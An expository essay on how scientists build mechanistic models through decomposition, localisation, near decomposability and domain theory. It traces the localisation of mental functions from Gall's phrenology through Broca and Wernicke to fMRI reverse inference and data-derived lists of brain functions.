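# Building Mechanistic Models by Decomposition and Localisation, and the Role of Domain Theory

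## How scientists build a mechanistic model from parts and functions

A mechanistic model describes how a system works by representing its parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce some behaviour of the whole. A mechanistic model of the heart, for example, describes how four chambers contract to pump blood and how valves stop the blood running backwards. Much of biology and psychology relies on such models.

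In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson (1993) describe two linked procedures that researchers use to build a mechanistic model. Decomposition means dividing a system's activity into simpler activities, or the system itself into parts. Localisation means assigning an activity to the part that performs it. Both begin as guesses, and much of the book is about how these guesses go wrong and what researchers do next.

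Philosophers had largely neglected how scientists arrive at theories. The logical positivists, long the dominant school in the philosophy of science, held that logic could analyse how scientists test a theory but not how they think of one. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of the book, Bechtel and Richardson treat discovery as a kind of problem-solving. People have limited memory, attention and patience, so they use shortcuts on hard problems, and a historian can look for the same shortcuts in the record of a science. Bechtel and Richardson do not claim that all science works this way. Decomposition and localisation suit ill-defined problems, in which nobody can yet say what a correct answer would look like.

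### The phenomenon and its mechanism

A phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity that a researcher wants to explain. One example is cellular respiration, the process by which cells take energy from food and store it in molecules of ATP, which they then use for other work. A cell can form only a limited amount of ATP for a given amount of oxygen. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), use this regularity to show what an explanation adds to a law. Someone can know the limit without knowing why it holds. It holds because the main ATP-forming step occurs three times within a chain of reactions that ends with the formation of water.

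They define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" because of its component parts, the operations of those parts, and the organisation of both. The coordinated working of the whole is responsible for one or more phenomena. Every operation involves at least one part. Usually an active part, such as an enzyme, starts or sustains an operation that changes a passive part, such as the substance the enzyme acts on.

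*Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an encyclopedia survey of the field, reports wide acceptance among philosophers of a definition of "mechanism" that leaves out "function" and so includes mechanisms that serve no purpose. The difference matters little for hearts and cells, and the 2005 definition has the advantage of naming what a researcher has to find.

The model is a diagram, a text, a set of equations or a computer program that describes the mechanism in the cell, and the description can be wrong.

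### Two ways of taking a system apart

Functional decomposition starts with what a system does and divides that into simpler operations. Biochemists, for example, divide respiration into three operations. Glycolysis breaks glucose down into a smaller molecule, pyruvate. The citric acid cycle (or Krebs cycle) extracts electrons from a product of pyruvate. The third operation couples two processes. Electron transport passes the electrons to oxygen, and oxidative phosphorylation uses the energy this releases to make ATP.

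Structural decomposition divides the thing itself into components. A cell biologist can see mitochondria, small bodies in the cell's cytoplasm, with a light microscope. In 1952 George Palade reported from electron microscopy that a mitochondrion has an outer membrane and an inner one, which folds into the interior in ridges called cristae. In 1964 Humberto Fernández-Morán and colleagues described small knobs on the cristae, which turned out to consist of an enzyme, ATPase. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, microscopists found the finer features of the mitochondrion several years before anyone recognised what they were for. The structural and functional decompositions often come from people in different fields, and both often need a good deal of adjustment before they fit together.

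Localisation links functions to parts. Glycolysis takes place in the cytoplasm, the citric acid cycle in the matrix (the inner substance of the mitochondrion), and electron transport with oxidative phosphorylation in the cristae. Cell biologists worked this out in the mid-twentieth century.

Only some ways of dividing a cell into parts help explain respiration. The philosopher Carl Craver points out that one can dice any system into cubes. The cubes would be parts of the cell, in that together they make up the whole. But one cube might contain some cytoplasm and half a mitochondrion, and no cube would perform any of the operations of respiration. To explain what a cube contributes, a biologist would have to describe the membranes and enzymes that run through it, and so would be dividing the cell differently. Craver calls a component that does perform one of the operations a working part.

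Researchers can find it hard to tell a working part from an arbitrary piece, and they sometimes doubt that a supposed part exists at all. Cytologists first reported the Golgi apparatus in the nineteenth century, but until the 1960s many suspected that it was an artefact of the way they prepared their specimens. Palade and Albert Claude argued this in 1949 because they could make structures that looked like the Golgi apparatus from materials much like the usual stains, with no living cell involved. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel from the ribosomes, where the cell assembles them, to the Golgi region, where the cell concentrates them into small sacs for secretion. After that, serious investigators, including Palade, no longer doubted that the Golgi apparatus was real.

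The better pictures of the 1950s presumably helped too, but linking the structure to an operation answered the objection in a way that another picture could not. If the structure were only a residue of staining, its position on the route of proteins bound for secretion would be a strange coincidence. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude more generally that a successful link supports both decompositions, and that a persistent failure to find one is a reason to doubt the part, the operation, or both.

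### What a disturbed system shows

It is hard to tell what each part of a system contributes when the system is working normally, so experimenters usually have to disturb it. In an inhibitory study, they damage, remove or poison a component and look for what the system can no longer do, as nineteenth-century physiologists did when they removed pieces of brain. In an excitatory study, they stimulate a component, as neuroscientists do when they apply current to the cortex, or inject a suspected intermediate substance, and then look for surplus output.

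Both can lead to the same mistake. The psychologist Richard Gregory observed that a radio may hum when someone removes a resistor, and that a careless investigator would conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. The experiment is sound and repeatable, but it shows what the damaged system does, while the researcher wants to know what the part does in an undamaged one. Bechtel and Richardson recommend using several inhibitory techniques together, but add that even then an account of component functions is complete and compelling only if it explains how the components interact in normal operation.

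A researcher can also start by conjecturing a set of operations that would produce the behaviour, then look for components that match. Bechtel and Richardson call this the synthetic strategy, and the approach from components upwards the analytic one. But many sets of operations could produce the same behaviour, so a researcher who has thought of one has little reason to suppose it is the one in use. In practice researchers need both strategies, since a conjecture helps them work out what a deficit might mean, and they can rule out conjectures that don't fit the deficits they find.

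### From one part to several

*Discovering Complexity* sets out the typical order of the search as a flowchart of choices, and its chapter titles follow much the same order. The flowchart includes what *Mechanisms in Science* calls "exit ramps" for cases in which an assumption fails.

The researcher begins by provisionally describing the phenomenon and identifying the system responsible for it. For respiration, biologists had settled on the cell by the end of the nineteenth century. Even at this stage, a researcher may stop and deny that a mechanism of the expected sort exists, which the book covers in a chapter called "The Rejection of Mechanism".

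Scientists usually start with the simplest guess, called direct localisation, which is that one part does the whole job. Franz Joseph Gall made this kind of guess when he assigned whole mental faculties to regions of the brain. The idea that a single enzyme, zymase, carries out fermentation was another. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that even a correct direct localisation explains little, because it identifies what produces the effect but not how. For example, saying that a cell respires because its mitochondria do leaves open how mitochondria respire.

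So the researcher divides the capacity into several operations and looks for a part that performs each. This is complex localisation, and the three-way division of respiration is an example. A part need not be one continuous region, and it may serve in several processes. But the components must have functions of their own, which a researcher can study and understand in isolation.

If localisation keeps failing, scientists may have misdescribed the phenomenon. Their description originally came from common sense and older theories, which may have drawn the phenomenon's boundary in the wrong place or treated several phenomena as one. Ylikoski takes an example from Robert Cummins and colleagues, who suggest that "the visual system" may not be a system but a collection of largely independent modules, most of which guide quick actions and play no part in building a conscious picture of the scene.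 If so, a neuroscientist looking for the components of a picture-building system would keep failing even if the experiments were sound.

Researchers start with a hypothesis that is probably too simple because a simple hypothesis is easier to learn from when it fails. If a one-component model makes a wrong prediction, there are few places to look for the error, whereas in a model with twelve interacting components it could be anywhere. This seems right, but it leaves open when to stop. Researchers can respond to every failure by dividing the system more finely or redescribing the phenomenon, and nobody says how many failures should convince them that the system can't be decomposed. Ylikoski's answer is that repeated failure should start to worry us, but that cognitive neuroscience was too young for that, and that the strategy had succeeded in biochemistry, cell biology and genetics. Those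 successes are a decent reason to try the strategy on a new system, but a much weaker reason to believe a particular result. Critiques such as *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies* argue that most complex biological systems violate the strategy's assumptions.

Once scientists have localised the operations, they must still recompose the mechanism, which means showing that these parts, performing these operations and organised as the model proposes, would produce the phenomenon. A list of operations and their locations does not show this. In respiration, glycolysis supplies pyruvate, which the cell converts to acetyl-CoA, a compound that feeds the citric acid cycle. When the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than the cycle can use, the surplus inhibits the enzyme that forms pyruvate, so the supply of pyruvate falls. A model that showed only a single arrow from glycolysis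 to the cycle would omit this feedback and get the rate of respiration wrong, even if it identified and located the parts correctly.

People are bad at following such loops in their heads. The psychologist Mary Hegarty timed people and tracked their eye movements as they worked out how simple pulley systems would move. They considered the pulleys one at a time, although all of them move at once, and found it considerably harder to reason backwards than forwards. Scientists therefore build a physical model or run equations on a computer when a system has much feedback.

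### Rules of thumb that fail in predictable ways

Bechtel and Richardson describe decomposition and localisation as heuristics, a term they take from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes heuristics as rules of thumb that suggest which paths a problem-solver should try first.

To show how many tries selective search can save, he describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly would need on average half of them, or fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve each dial separately in fifty tries on average, or five hundred in all. This saving depends entirely on the clicks marking the correct settings. If the clicks were unrelated to the correct settings,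 the burglar would finish just as fast but fail to open the safe.

Researchers who use a scientific heuristic assume something about the form of the answer. This leaves them far fewer possibilities to examine, but they will go wrong where the assumption is false. Bechtel and Richardson stress that these failures are systematic, so someone who knows the assumption behind a heuristic can predict which systems it will fail for. But at the outset, researchers often do not know whether the assumption holds for their system.

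Assumptions can also be stronger or weaker, as the chapter illustrates with two early computer programs. DENDRAL identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements such as mass spectra. Its designers built in rules about valence and chemical stability so that it generated only chemically possible molecules. It then predicted the spectrum of each and picked the best match. This made DENDRAL very efficient, but it was useless outside organic chemistry. BACON searched tables of numbers from any field for simple quantitative relations. It recovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own data, and also found Galileo's principle of uniform acceleration and Ohm's law. But it could find only laws of a few mathematical forms, and those laws related measured quantities without mentioning any parts.

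### Near decomposability, with numbers

Scientists who use decomposition and localisation assume that the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. Simon explained the idea with a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions.

Put four compartments in a row, A, B, C and D. Heat flows between neighbours in proportion to their difference in temperature. The coupling, meaning the rate of flow per degree of difference, is 1 between A and B and 1 between C and D, but only 0.01 between B and C. For the first pair this gives

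dA/dt = −(A − B)

dB/dt = (A − B) − 0.01(B − C)

and the second pair is the mirror image. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the gap between A and B, which is −2(A − B) + 0.01(B − C). The second term is tiny, so the gap shrinks at a rate of about 2. The difference between the average temperature of the first pair and that of the second changes only through the weak link, and it shrinks at a rate of about 0.01. (The exact decay rates for the whole system are 2, 2.01 and 0.00995.)

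If the four compartments start at 100, 60, 30 and 10 degrees, after 3 units of time they are at about 79.4, 79.0, 21.0 and 20.6. The temperatures within each pair are now almost equal, but the pairs have hardly begun to affect each other. A researcher who studied only the first pair, unaware of the second, would have predicted 80 degrees for both compartments and been off by a degree or less. After 300 units the temperatures are about 51.5, 51.5, 48.5 and 48.5, and the same prediction is off by about 28.5 degrees. But by then the detail inside each pair no longer matters, and one thermometer per pair is enough to follow what happens. These are the two properties that Simon gives for nearly decomposable systems. Over short times each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long times it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

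If the weak coupling is raised from 0.01 to 1, the decay rates become roughly 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The pairs then no longer settle internally long before they settle with each other. The first pair is still a piece of the row, but studying it alone is no longer a good approximation at any useful timescale.

Strong interaction also multiplies what a researcher has to keep track of. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, in which ten genes each have two variants. If the genes pass to offspring independently, the researcher can treat each gene separately and follow about twenty frequencies. If they are linked, the researcher has to follow all 1,024 combinations of variants.

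Simon argued that most of the complex things around us should contain stable intermediate units, because complex things evolve far faster when they can form out of such units. He illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of a thousand parts. Whenever they are interrupted, any unfinished assembly falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units, while Tempus builds each watch in one go. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus will need about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

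The argument concerns only how systems arise. Richard Levins and William Wimsatt replied that once parts live together they adapt to one another and specialise, which makes the system less decomposable over time. Mitochondria, for example, descend from independent organisms, but nobody could now understand how they work without the rest of the cell. Bechtel and Richardson accept the reply and leave open how decomposable natural systems are. They also quote Simon's remark that important systems that are complex without being hierarchic "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and understanding". If he is right, the strategy's textbook successes come partly from systems on which it was bound to work, and appeals to its record should be more cautious.

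### Where domain theory comes in

Near decomposability means only that a system has separable parts. To work out which parts it has and what they do, a researcher draws on domain theory, which is what a field already accepts about the kinds of parts its systems contain and what those parts can do. Bechtel and Richardson, who refer to domain-specific knowledge and restrictions, hold that without detailed restrictions of this kind, problem-solvers reach "rough approximations at best".

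Domain theory affects the procedure at five points. The full list is a reconstruction, but several items have a clear source.

| Point of entry | In the case of respiration | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the phenomenon | Describing respiration as the storage of food energy in ATP | Ylikoski, following Bechtel and Richardson: earlier theories and common sense first pick out the system |
| Listing possible parts | Organelles, membranes, enzymes | Reconstruction, by analogy with DENDRAL's list of permitted molecules |
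| Listing possible operations | Oxidation, reduction, adding or removing water | Bechtel and Richardson, through the case of Liebig; Bechtel and Abrahamsen in general terms |
| Choosing experiments | Which enzyme to poison, which intermediate to inject | Mostly reconstruction; Bechtel and Richardson say only that experimental methods reflect current theories |
| Judging a model plausible | Whether the proposed steps resemble reactions that chemists already know | Bechtel and Richardson, directly |

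They say explicitly that scientists judge a proposed mechanism's plausibility by its likeness to machines they can build, such as clockwork in Newton's day or computers now, and to natural systems they already understand. The science and technology of the time therefore limit which mechanisms anyone will take seriously.

Justus Liebig's 1842 account of nutrition shows how much a field's assumptions can contribute to a model and how they can mislead. Liebig knew the chemical composition of food and waste products and the basic reactions of chemistry. From these he worked out a complete set of transformations from food to waste. Because food is chemically more complex than waste, he assumed that animals only break substances down. The model fit the data he used, but it was wrong because animals also build up complex substances, as the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed. Exposing the error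 took experiments on what happens inside the animal, since more measurements of food and waste would not have revealed it.

Ylikoski adds that without psychological and computational theories to divide a mental capacity into operations, a neuroscientist "would not know what to localize", no matter how good the scanner is.

Domain theory does not determine everything in advance, though. Microscopists found the cristae and their knobs before they knew what either was for, and biologists came to accept the Golgi apparatus as a part of the cell even though two of the best researchers in the field disagreed.

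### Models fitted to data

Machine learning is another way to get a model that predicts what a system will do, and it can need much less prior knowledge of the system. A programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, rather than a specific rule for turning inputs into outputs. An algorithm then tunes the numbers until the formula gives roughly the right outputs for a collection of examples, called the training data. A neural network is a formula of this sort, made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on. The name comes from a loose likeness to nerve cells, but most neural networks are not models of a brain or of any other particular thing.

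A data-driven model gets its input-output relation from fitting to data, and its internal elements need not stand for parts of the system under study. The philosophers Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger contrast it with a process-based model, in which the modeller writes equations for processes that researchers in the field believe are at work. A process-based climate model, for example, has one term for the heat that the air carries and another for the sunlight that the ice reflects. When a neural network is trained on weather records, nobody chooses any of its weights to represent the ice.

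Philosophers of mechanism use the term "phenomenal model" for a model that describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and what alters the relation between them, but not what happens inside. *Mechanisms in Science* reports that, to explain how the mechanism works, a model must have variables that correspond to components, activities or organisation in the real system, though it need not include every detail. Fitting a network to inputs and outputs does not by itself ensure that correspondence. It may still arise, so it has to be checked for each network.

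A model's success in predicting selected quantities is not enough to show which physical mechanisms it has captured. *The central role of scientific goals in modeling complex multiscale systems* (2026) warns that a data-driven climate model can reproduce the statistics of its training data and still respond wrongly when something perturbs the climate. The paper makes the same criticism of process-based models, whose builders can tune a few parameters until the model matches past observations, even though it still misrepresents how the climate changes under new conditions. Equations that name real processes therefore do not guarantee that a model will respond correctly, although a critic can at least use them to identify which process to check.

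In practice, many models combine physical theory with components learned from data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes CliMA, a model of the whole Earth system that is built on physical conservation laws and uses data-driven components where observations are plentiful. In the snow component, for example, the modellers let the data determine how the snow behaves, within constraints that conserve water mass and energy, so the component cannot fit the records by creating water out of nothing.

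## Choosing mental functions to place in the brain, from Gall to brain imaging

Liebig could take his list of possible operations from chemistry. Researchers who want to localise mental functions in the brain also need a list, but psychology has never had one that everybody accepts. They have to choose functions such as memory or courage beforehand, because dissecting or scanning a brain does not show which functions to look for.

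### Gall's twenty-seven faculties

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician who worked in Vienna and later in Paris, started from his recollection that the classmates who were better than him at learning by heart had large, protruding eyes. He concluded that memory for words sits in the part of the brain behind the eyes. He then collected skulls and plaster casts and examined heads in prisons, asylums and schools, looking for people with an extreme talent or vice. If several people with the same trait had a bump in the same place, he put the organ for that trait there.

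Gall's choice of faculties was more thoughtful than his evidence for their location. Philosophers of the time divided the mind into general powers such as perception, memory, judgement and will. Gall objected that everyone has these, so they cannot explain why one child is musical and another quarrelsome. He wanted faculties that vary independently between people and between species, and he ended up with 27, including love of offspring, cunning, a sense of place and musical talent. He also included an instinct to murder, which he combined with meat-eating because the skulls of carnivores seemed to him to bulge above the ears.

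To infer a faculty from a bump on the skull, Gall had to assume that each faculty has its own organ in the brain, that a stronger faculty has a larger organ, and that the skull, being soft in childhood, takes the shape of the brain beneath it. He had no independent evidence for any of these assumptions. His followers, who called the doctrine phrenology, were no more careful. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) cites George Combe's 1835 textbook, which included flat places on the heads of peoples Combe took to be peaceable as evidence for an organ of combativeness. When the shape of a head did not fit the person's character, a phrenologist could always claim that another faculty held the expected one in check.

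Gall's approach is a pure case of direct localisation, since he took whole capacities more or less as he saw them in people's behaviour. Even if he had placed the organ of music correctly, that would not have explained how a brain recognises a melody.

### Flourens and the undivided cortex

Critics attacked the idea of separate organs from the start. In the *Edinburgh Review* in 1815, John Gordon called phrenology "a piece of thorough quackery from beginning to end", as Parker Jones and colleagues report. He argued that patients had lost pieces of almost every region of the brain with no effect on their intellect or inclinations.

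The French physiologist Pierre Flourens turned this into an experimental programme in the 1820s. He removed parts of the brain from living animals, mostly birds and small mammals, and watched what they could still do. Animals without a cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain below the hemispheres, could still move but could not coordinate their movements. Damage to a small region of the brainstem stopped an animal's breathing. A pigeon without its cerebral hemispheres could stand, fly if thrown into the air, and swallow food placed in its beak, but it did nothing on its own initiative and did not seem to perceive anything.

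Flourens localised functions in the large divisions of the brain but refused to divide the hemispheres themselves. When he sliced them away little by little, from the front, the back or the side, perception, judgement and will all weakened together. If he stopped early enough, all three faculties recovered together. He concluded that the hemispheres work as a single unit, and he later wrote a book against phrenology that also defended the unity of the mind on philosophical grounds.

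Flourens's experiments were far better than anything Gall did. But Flourens looked for the loss of perception, judgement and will, a list close to the philosophers' one that Gall had rejected, and he tested for it by observing whether a bird ate, moved about and reacted to things. If the cortex has separate parts for, say, moving a forelimb and recognising a shape, removing a slice that includes a little of each will look like a general weakening. Pigeons are also poor subjects for studying anything resembling speech. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied weak currents to the cortex of dogs and found that different spots near the front moved different muscles on the opposite side of the body, whereas Flourens had believed that the cortex had no direct part in movement.

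### From a centre for speech to a model of language

By then the French surgeon Paul Broca had found a better candidate for a localised function. In April 1861 a man named Leborgne came under his care with a severe leg infection. Leborgne was 51 and had lived in the hospital for 21 years. He could say almost nothing except the syllable "tan", usually twice, though he seemed to understand most of what people said to him and could move his tongue and lips. He died within a week. Broca examined his brain and found a large area of damage in the left frontal lobe.

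The damage was too large for Broca to identify one responsible spot from it alone, so he used the history of the illness. Leborgne had lost his speech at about 30, and his right arm had begun to weaken about ten years later. Broca inferred that the disease had begun where the damage was worst, in the third frontal convolution, and had spread from there. He therefore placed the "faculty of articulate language" in that convolution. This was a fair but not secure inference from one brain. When Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned the preserved brain in 2007, they found that the damage extended deep into the white matter and included fibres that connect the frontal lobe with regions further back.

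Broca's method was new, but his category was partly inherited. Gall had a faculty of language, and the physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, who admired him, had argued since 1825 that speech depends on the frontal lobes. What Broca did was narrow the faculty. He separated the ability to articulate words from the ability to understand them and from the strength of the muscles, because his patient had lost the first and kept much of the other two. The result is still a direct localisation, of a smaller capacity. (The place was also wrong by the phrenologists' own maps, which put language below the eye.)

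In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients with nearly the opposite problem. They spoke fluently but used wrong or garbled words, and they understood little of what they heard. Wernicke connected this with damage further back, in the upper part of the left temporal lobe. He then asked what each region contributes when a person talks, rather than just adding a "faculty of understanding" to the map as a second centre.

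He proposed that the temporal region stores the sounds of words and the frontal region stores the movements needed to pronounce them. A bundle of fibres connects the two. A child who learns to speak hears a word, stores its sound, and passes it forward to be imitated. In an adult the stored sound still guides and corrects the movements, which is why people who have lost it go on talking but choose the wrong words. From this arrangement Wernicke could work out what should follow from damage in each place:

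| Damage | Understanding of speech | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal region | Largely intact | Halting or nearly absent |
| Temporal region | Poor | Fluent, with many wrong words |
| Pathway between them | Intact | Fluent, with wrong words that the speaker notices |

The last row shows a disorder that Wernicke predicted from the model before anyone had clearly described it. Neurologists now call it conduction aphasia, and later work found that these patients have particular trouble repeating what they hear.

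This is a complex localisation, since no part of the model is responsible for language by itself. Losing the connection between two regions therefore has its own effect, even when both regions survive. Someone working only from a list of centres would have no reason to expect this effect.

Wernicke took his operations from physiology. His teacher, Theodor Meynert, had taught that the back of the brain mainly receives sensations, that the front mainly produces movements, and that fibres link the two. Wernicke treated speech as a special case of this scheme. He also held that only very elementary mental functions have definite places in the cortex, and that anything more complicated depends on the connections between them. Much of the anatomy has needed revision, and neither region is as uniform as he thought. But his list of functions had independent support that Gall's lacked, because other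 people could study sensation and movement without any theory of language.

### A test of phrenology with brain scans

Parker Jones and colleagues were the first to test Gall's claim with modern data, partly as a joke and partly because they think scientists should test unfashionable ideas. They used scans of all 5,724 people, aged 45 to 78, in the first brain imaging release from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

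The researchers extracted the outer surface of the head from each scan and discarded the brain data. They aligned the heads to a common template, measured the curvature of the scalp at 40,962 points, and smoothed the result over about half the width of a fingertip to imitate a phrenologist's touch. In the study's questionnaires, they found answers that could stand in for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties. They used the number of sexual partners for the impulse to propagate, beef consumption for the murderous instinct, and the number of cars in the household for acquisitiveness. At each point on the scalp, they tested whether curvature was associated with these answers, adjusting for age and sex and correcting for the very large number of tests.

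The researchers found no significant relationships, but they reported results for only eleven of the 23 faculties. Too few participants fell into the categories for the other twelve, most of which had been matched with occupations such as banker or poet. A proxy such as beef consumption is also so loose that a null result is weak evidence about any faculty, as the researchers more or less admit.

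Their second comparison is more damaging because it needs no list of faculties. If the skull took its shape from the brain, the curvature of the scalp should follow the folding of the cortex beneath, but it hardly does. Even the strongest relationships, which were in the face, where phrenologists mostly did not look, explained at most about 2.5% of the variation. (The paper prints 0.025% explained and 97.5% unexplained, which cannot both be right.) Without that link between skull and brain, bumps would not show where functions are located, even to someone with a perfect list of them.

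Gall's list of mental faculties has held up better than his claim that bumps on the skull reveal them. Parker Jones and colleagues point out that several of the faculties appear under other names in modern imaging. Researchers have linked arithmetic skill to a region called the angular gyrus, and viewing a romantic partner to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In 1998 surgeons made a patient laugh by stimulating a spot near Gall's organ of mirth. Parker Jones and colleagues think this match was luck, and with 27 organs spread over one head, some chance matches are likely. But the resemblance between the lists is uncomfortable, because it leaves open whether the modern names are a better guide to what the brain does.

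### One region, many tasks

In the 1990s, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve-cell activity, let researchers look for where mental functions occur in the brains of healthy people. A typical study compares scans from two tasks that are supposed to differ in one mental process. Thousands of these studies have shown that many regions are active in tasks with very different names. The insula and the anterior cingulate, for example, are active in a large share of all experiments.

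When a scan shows only that different tasks activate the same region, at least two explanations fit. The region may do several different things, or it may do one thing that the tasks have in common, in which case psychologists have divided the tasks wrongly.

The choice of mental functions matters in the case of language and memory, which textbooks treat as separate domains. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) describes evidence that links them. Three patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure known mainly for its part in forming new memories, named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people, although they had no typical language deficit on standard tests. People with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that first affects language, do worse than healthy people on tests of memory for recent events, even when the material is not verbal. Recordings of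 brain rhythms also look similar when people retrieve a word and when they recognise something they saw earlier.

One could conclude that finding a word is a form of remembering, that the two are different but share some mechanisms, or that one depends on the other. Piai and colleagues asked related questions in an informal poll of 89 audience members at a neuropsychology workshop. Most of those who answered thought that overlap in brain activity was not a good criterion for treating two domains as a single domain, and most thought the same of overlap in impairment. This result is remarkable because much of the field relies on these two kinds of evidence.

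Researchers also disagree about how far brain data should change the list of mental functions. Some expect to keep the familiar categories with small corrections. Others would merge or drop categories that do not match how the brain is organised, and a few want to replace the whole vocabulary with one derived from the data.

### Inferring a mental process from an active region

A doubtful list of mental functions does most harm when researchers infer a mental function from brain activity. Suppose people make a moral choice in a scanner, a region known from studies of emotion becomes active, and the researcher concludes that the choice involved emotion. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference and showed how to work out its strength. The original studies established that emotion tends to activate the region. But the researcher needs to know how likely emotion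 is when the region is active, which also depends on how often the region is active without emotion.

Poldrack took Broca's area and language as an example and counted experiments in BrainMap, a database of imaging results. Of 869 experiments on language, 166 reported activity in the area, or 19.1%. Of 2,353 other experiments, 199 did, or 8.5%. Write L for "the task involves language" and A for "the area is active". Bayes' rule gives

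P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

If the researcher thought beforehand that the task was as likely as not to involve language, so that P(L) = 0.5, activity in the brain's most famous language area raises the probability to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or about 69%. If the researcher starts instead from 27%, the share of language experiments in the database, the probability rises only to 45%, and the task is still more likely not to involve language.

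The inference is weak because 8.5% of the other experiments also activated the area. If only 1% had, the first calculation would have given 95%, even though only 19.1% of the language experiments activated it. Activity in a region is good evidence of what a person is doing only if the region is selective, so regions that respond to nearly everything are the least useful for this kind of inference.

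The calculation also depends on how someone labelled each experiment, as language or not language. If a task in which people hold a list of words in mind is labelled as memory, its activity in Broca's area counts towards the 8.5% and weakens the inference, whereas labelling it as language strengthens the inference. The arithmetic is correct either way, so it cannot show which label is right.

### Lists derived by computer

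If experts can't agree on a list of mental functions, perhaps a computer can extract one from the results. Poldrack was involved in several attempts, including *Discovering relations between mind, brain, and mental disorders using topic mapping* (Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues, 2012). The most ambitious so far is *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (Beam, Potts and colleagues, 2021). Beam and colleagues collected 18,155 articles that reported about 605,000 locations of brain activity, and assigned the locations to 118 brain structures. They also searched the texts for 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks.

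The first step was to measure how strongly each term goes with each structure. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur in the same article with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [ P(term and structure) / ( P(term) × P(structure) ) ]

A rare term can score very high for a brain structure if it appears almost only in articles that report that structure, as "face identification task" does for the left amygdala. The computer then grouped structures with similar profiles into circuits. This score was less useful for naming the circuits, because none of the 25 highest-scoring terms for the left amygdala occurred in more than 0.2% of articles. So the researchers switched to a correlation that favours common terms, and got "fear", "emotion" and "memory". They chose the number of terms per circuit that best let them predict structures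 from terms and terms from structures.

With six groups, the domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Some of these differ from the familiar categories their names suggest. The memory domain includes much of emotion, and the manipulation domain combines responding to a stimulus with processing it, which psychologists have long treated as separate.

Beam and colleagues compared this list with two that experts had written. The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) are a set of basic mental functions that the US National Institute of Mental Health drew up to guide psychiatric research. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) is the standard list of psychiatric diagnoses. The new domains predicted the link between functions and structures better than either expert list when tested on articles that the computer had not used to build them. The margin over RDoC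 was real but small, between 0.02 and 0.05 for predicting structures from terms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new domains also divided the literature into more distinct subfields than RDoC did. They described the individual articles assigned to each domain better than the DSM did, but not better than RDoC.

The test favours the computer's list somewhat. The held-out articles come from the same field as the others, so if neuroscientists tend to write "fear" whenever they see the amygdala, a list that reflects that habit will predict new articles well whether or not the habit is sound. The 1,683 terms also came from public lists, including RDoC, so the method could regroup existing words but could not propose a function that nobody had named. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that such biases affect both the articles and their framework, but they have a partial answer.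 When they repeated the procedure without the brain locations, the resulting list looked more like the experts' lists, so the brain data had changed the grouping.

The method also doesn't settle how many functions there are. With eight groups instead of six, emotion separates from memory, and the amygdala and hippocampus fall into different circuits. With 22, memory splits further, into groups that include recall and encoding. Beam and colleagues say that no number is optimal. A similar clustering of terms from the literature in *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* produced 16 networks, including separate ones for mood, sleep and aversion.

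More recent work starts from brain scans instead of words. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, analysed 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that together can reproduce many measured ones. A model with eight specific patterns and one general pattern fitted the maps better than RDoC's categories did, and by most measures it also fitted better on maps the researchers had held back. They recommend splitting RDoC's broad category of "cognitive systems" and adding one for activity that all tasks share.

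That general pattern may reflect how psychologists run experiments in a scanner at least as much as anything general about the mind. It consists mainly of visual and motor regions, and in most of the tasks that produced it, people looked at a screen. The only two maps that did not share it came from tasks in which people pressed a button after hearing a sound.

*Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, a follow-up by Quah, Madsen and colleagues, repeated the comparison within each of 741 people who had done the same seven tasks. Factors derived from the data again fit clearly better than RDoC, averaging 0.159 on one common measure of misfit, against 0.207 for RDoC. But the usual rule of thumb is that an acceptable model scores below about 0.08, so even the data-derived factors do not describe these brains well.

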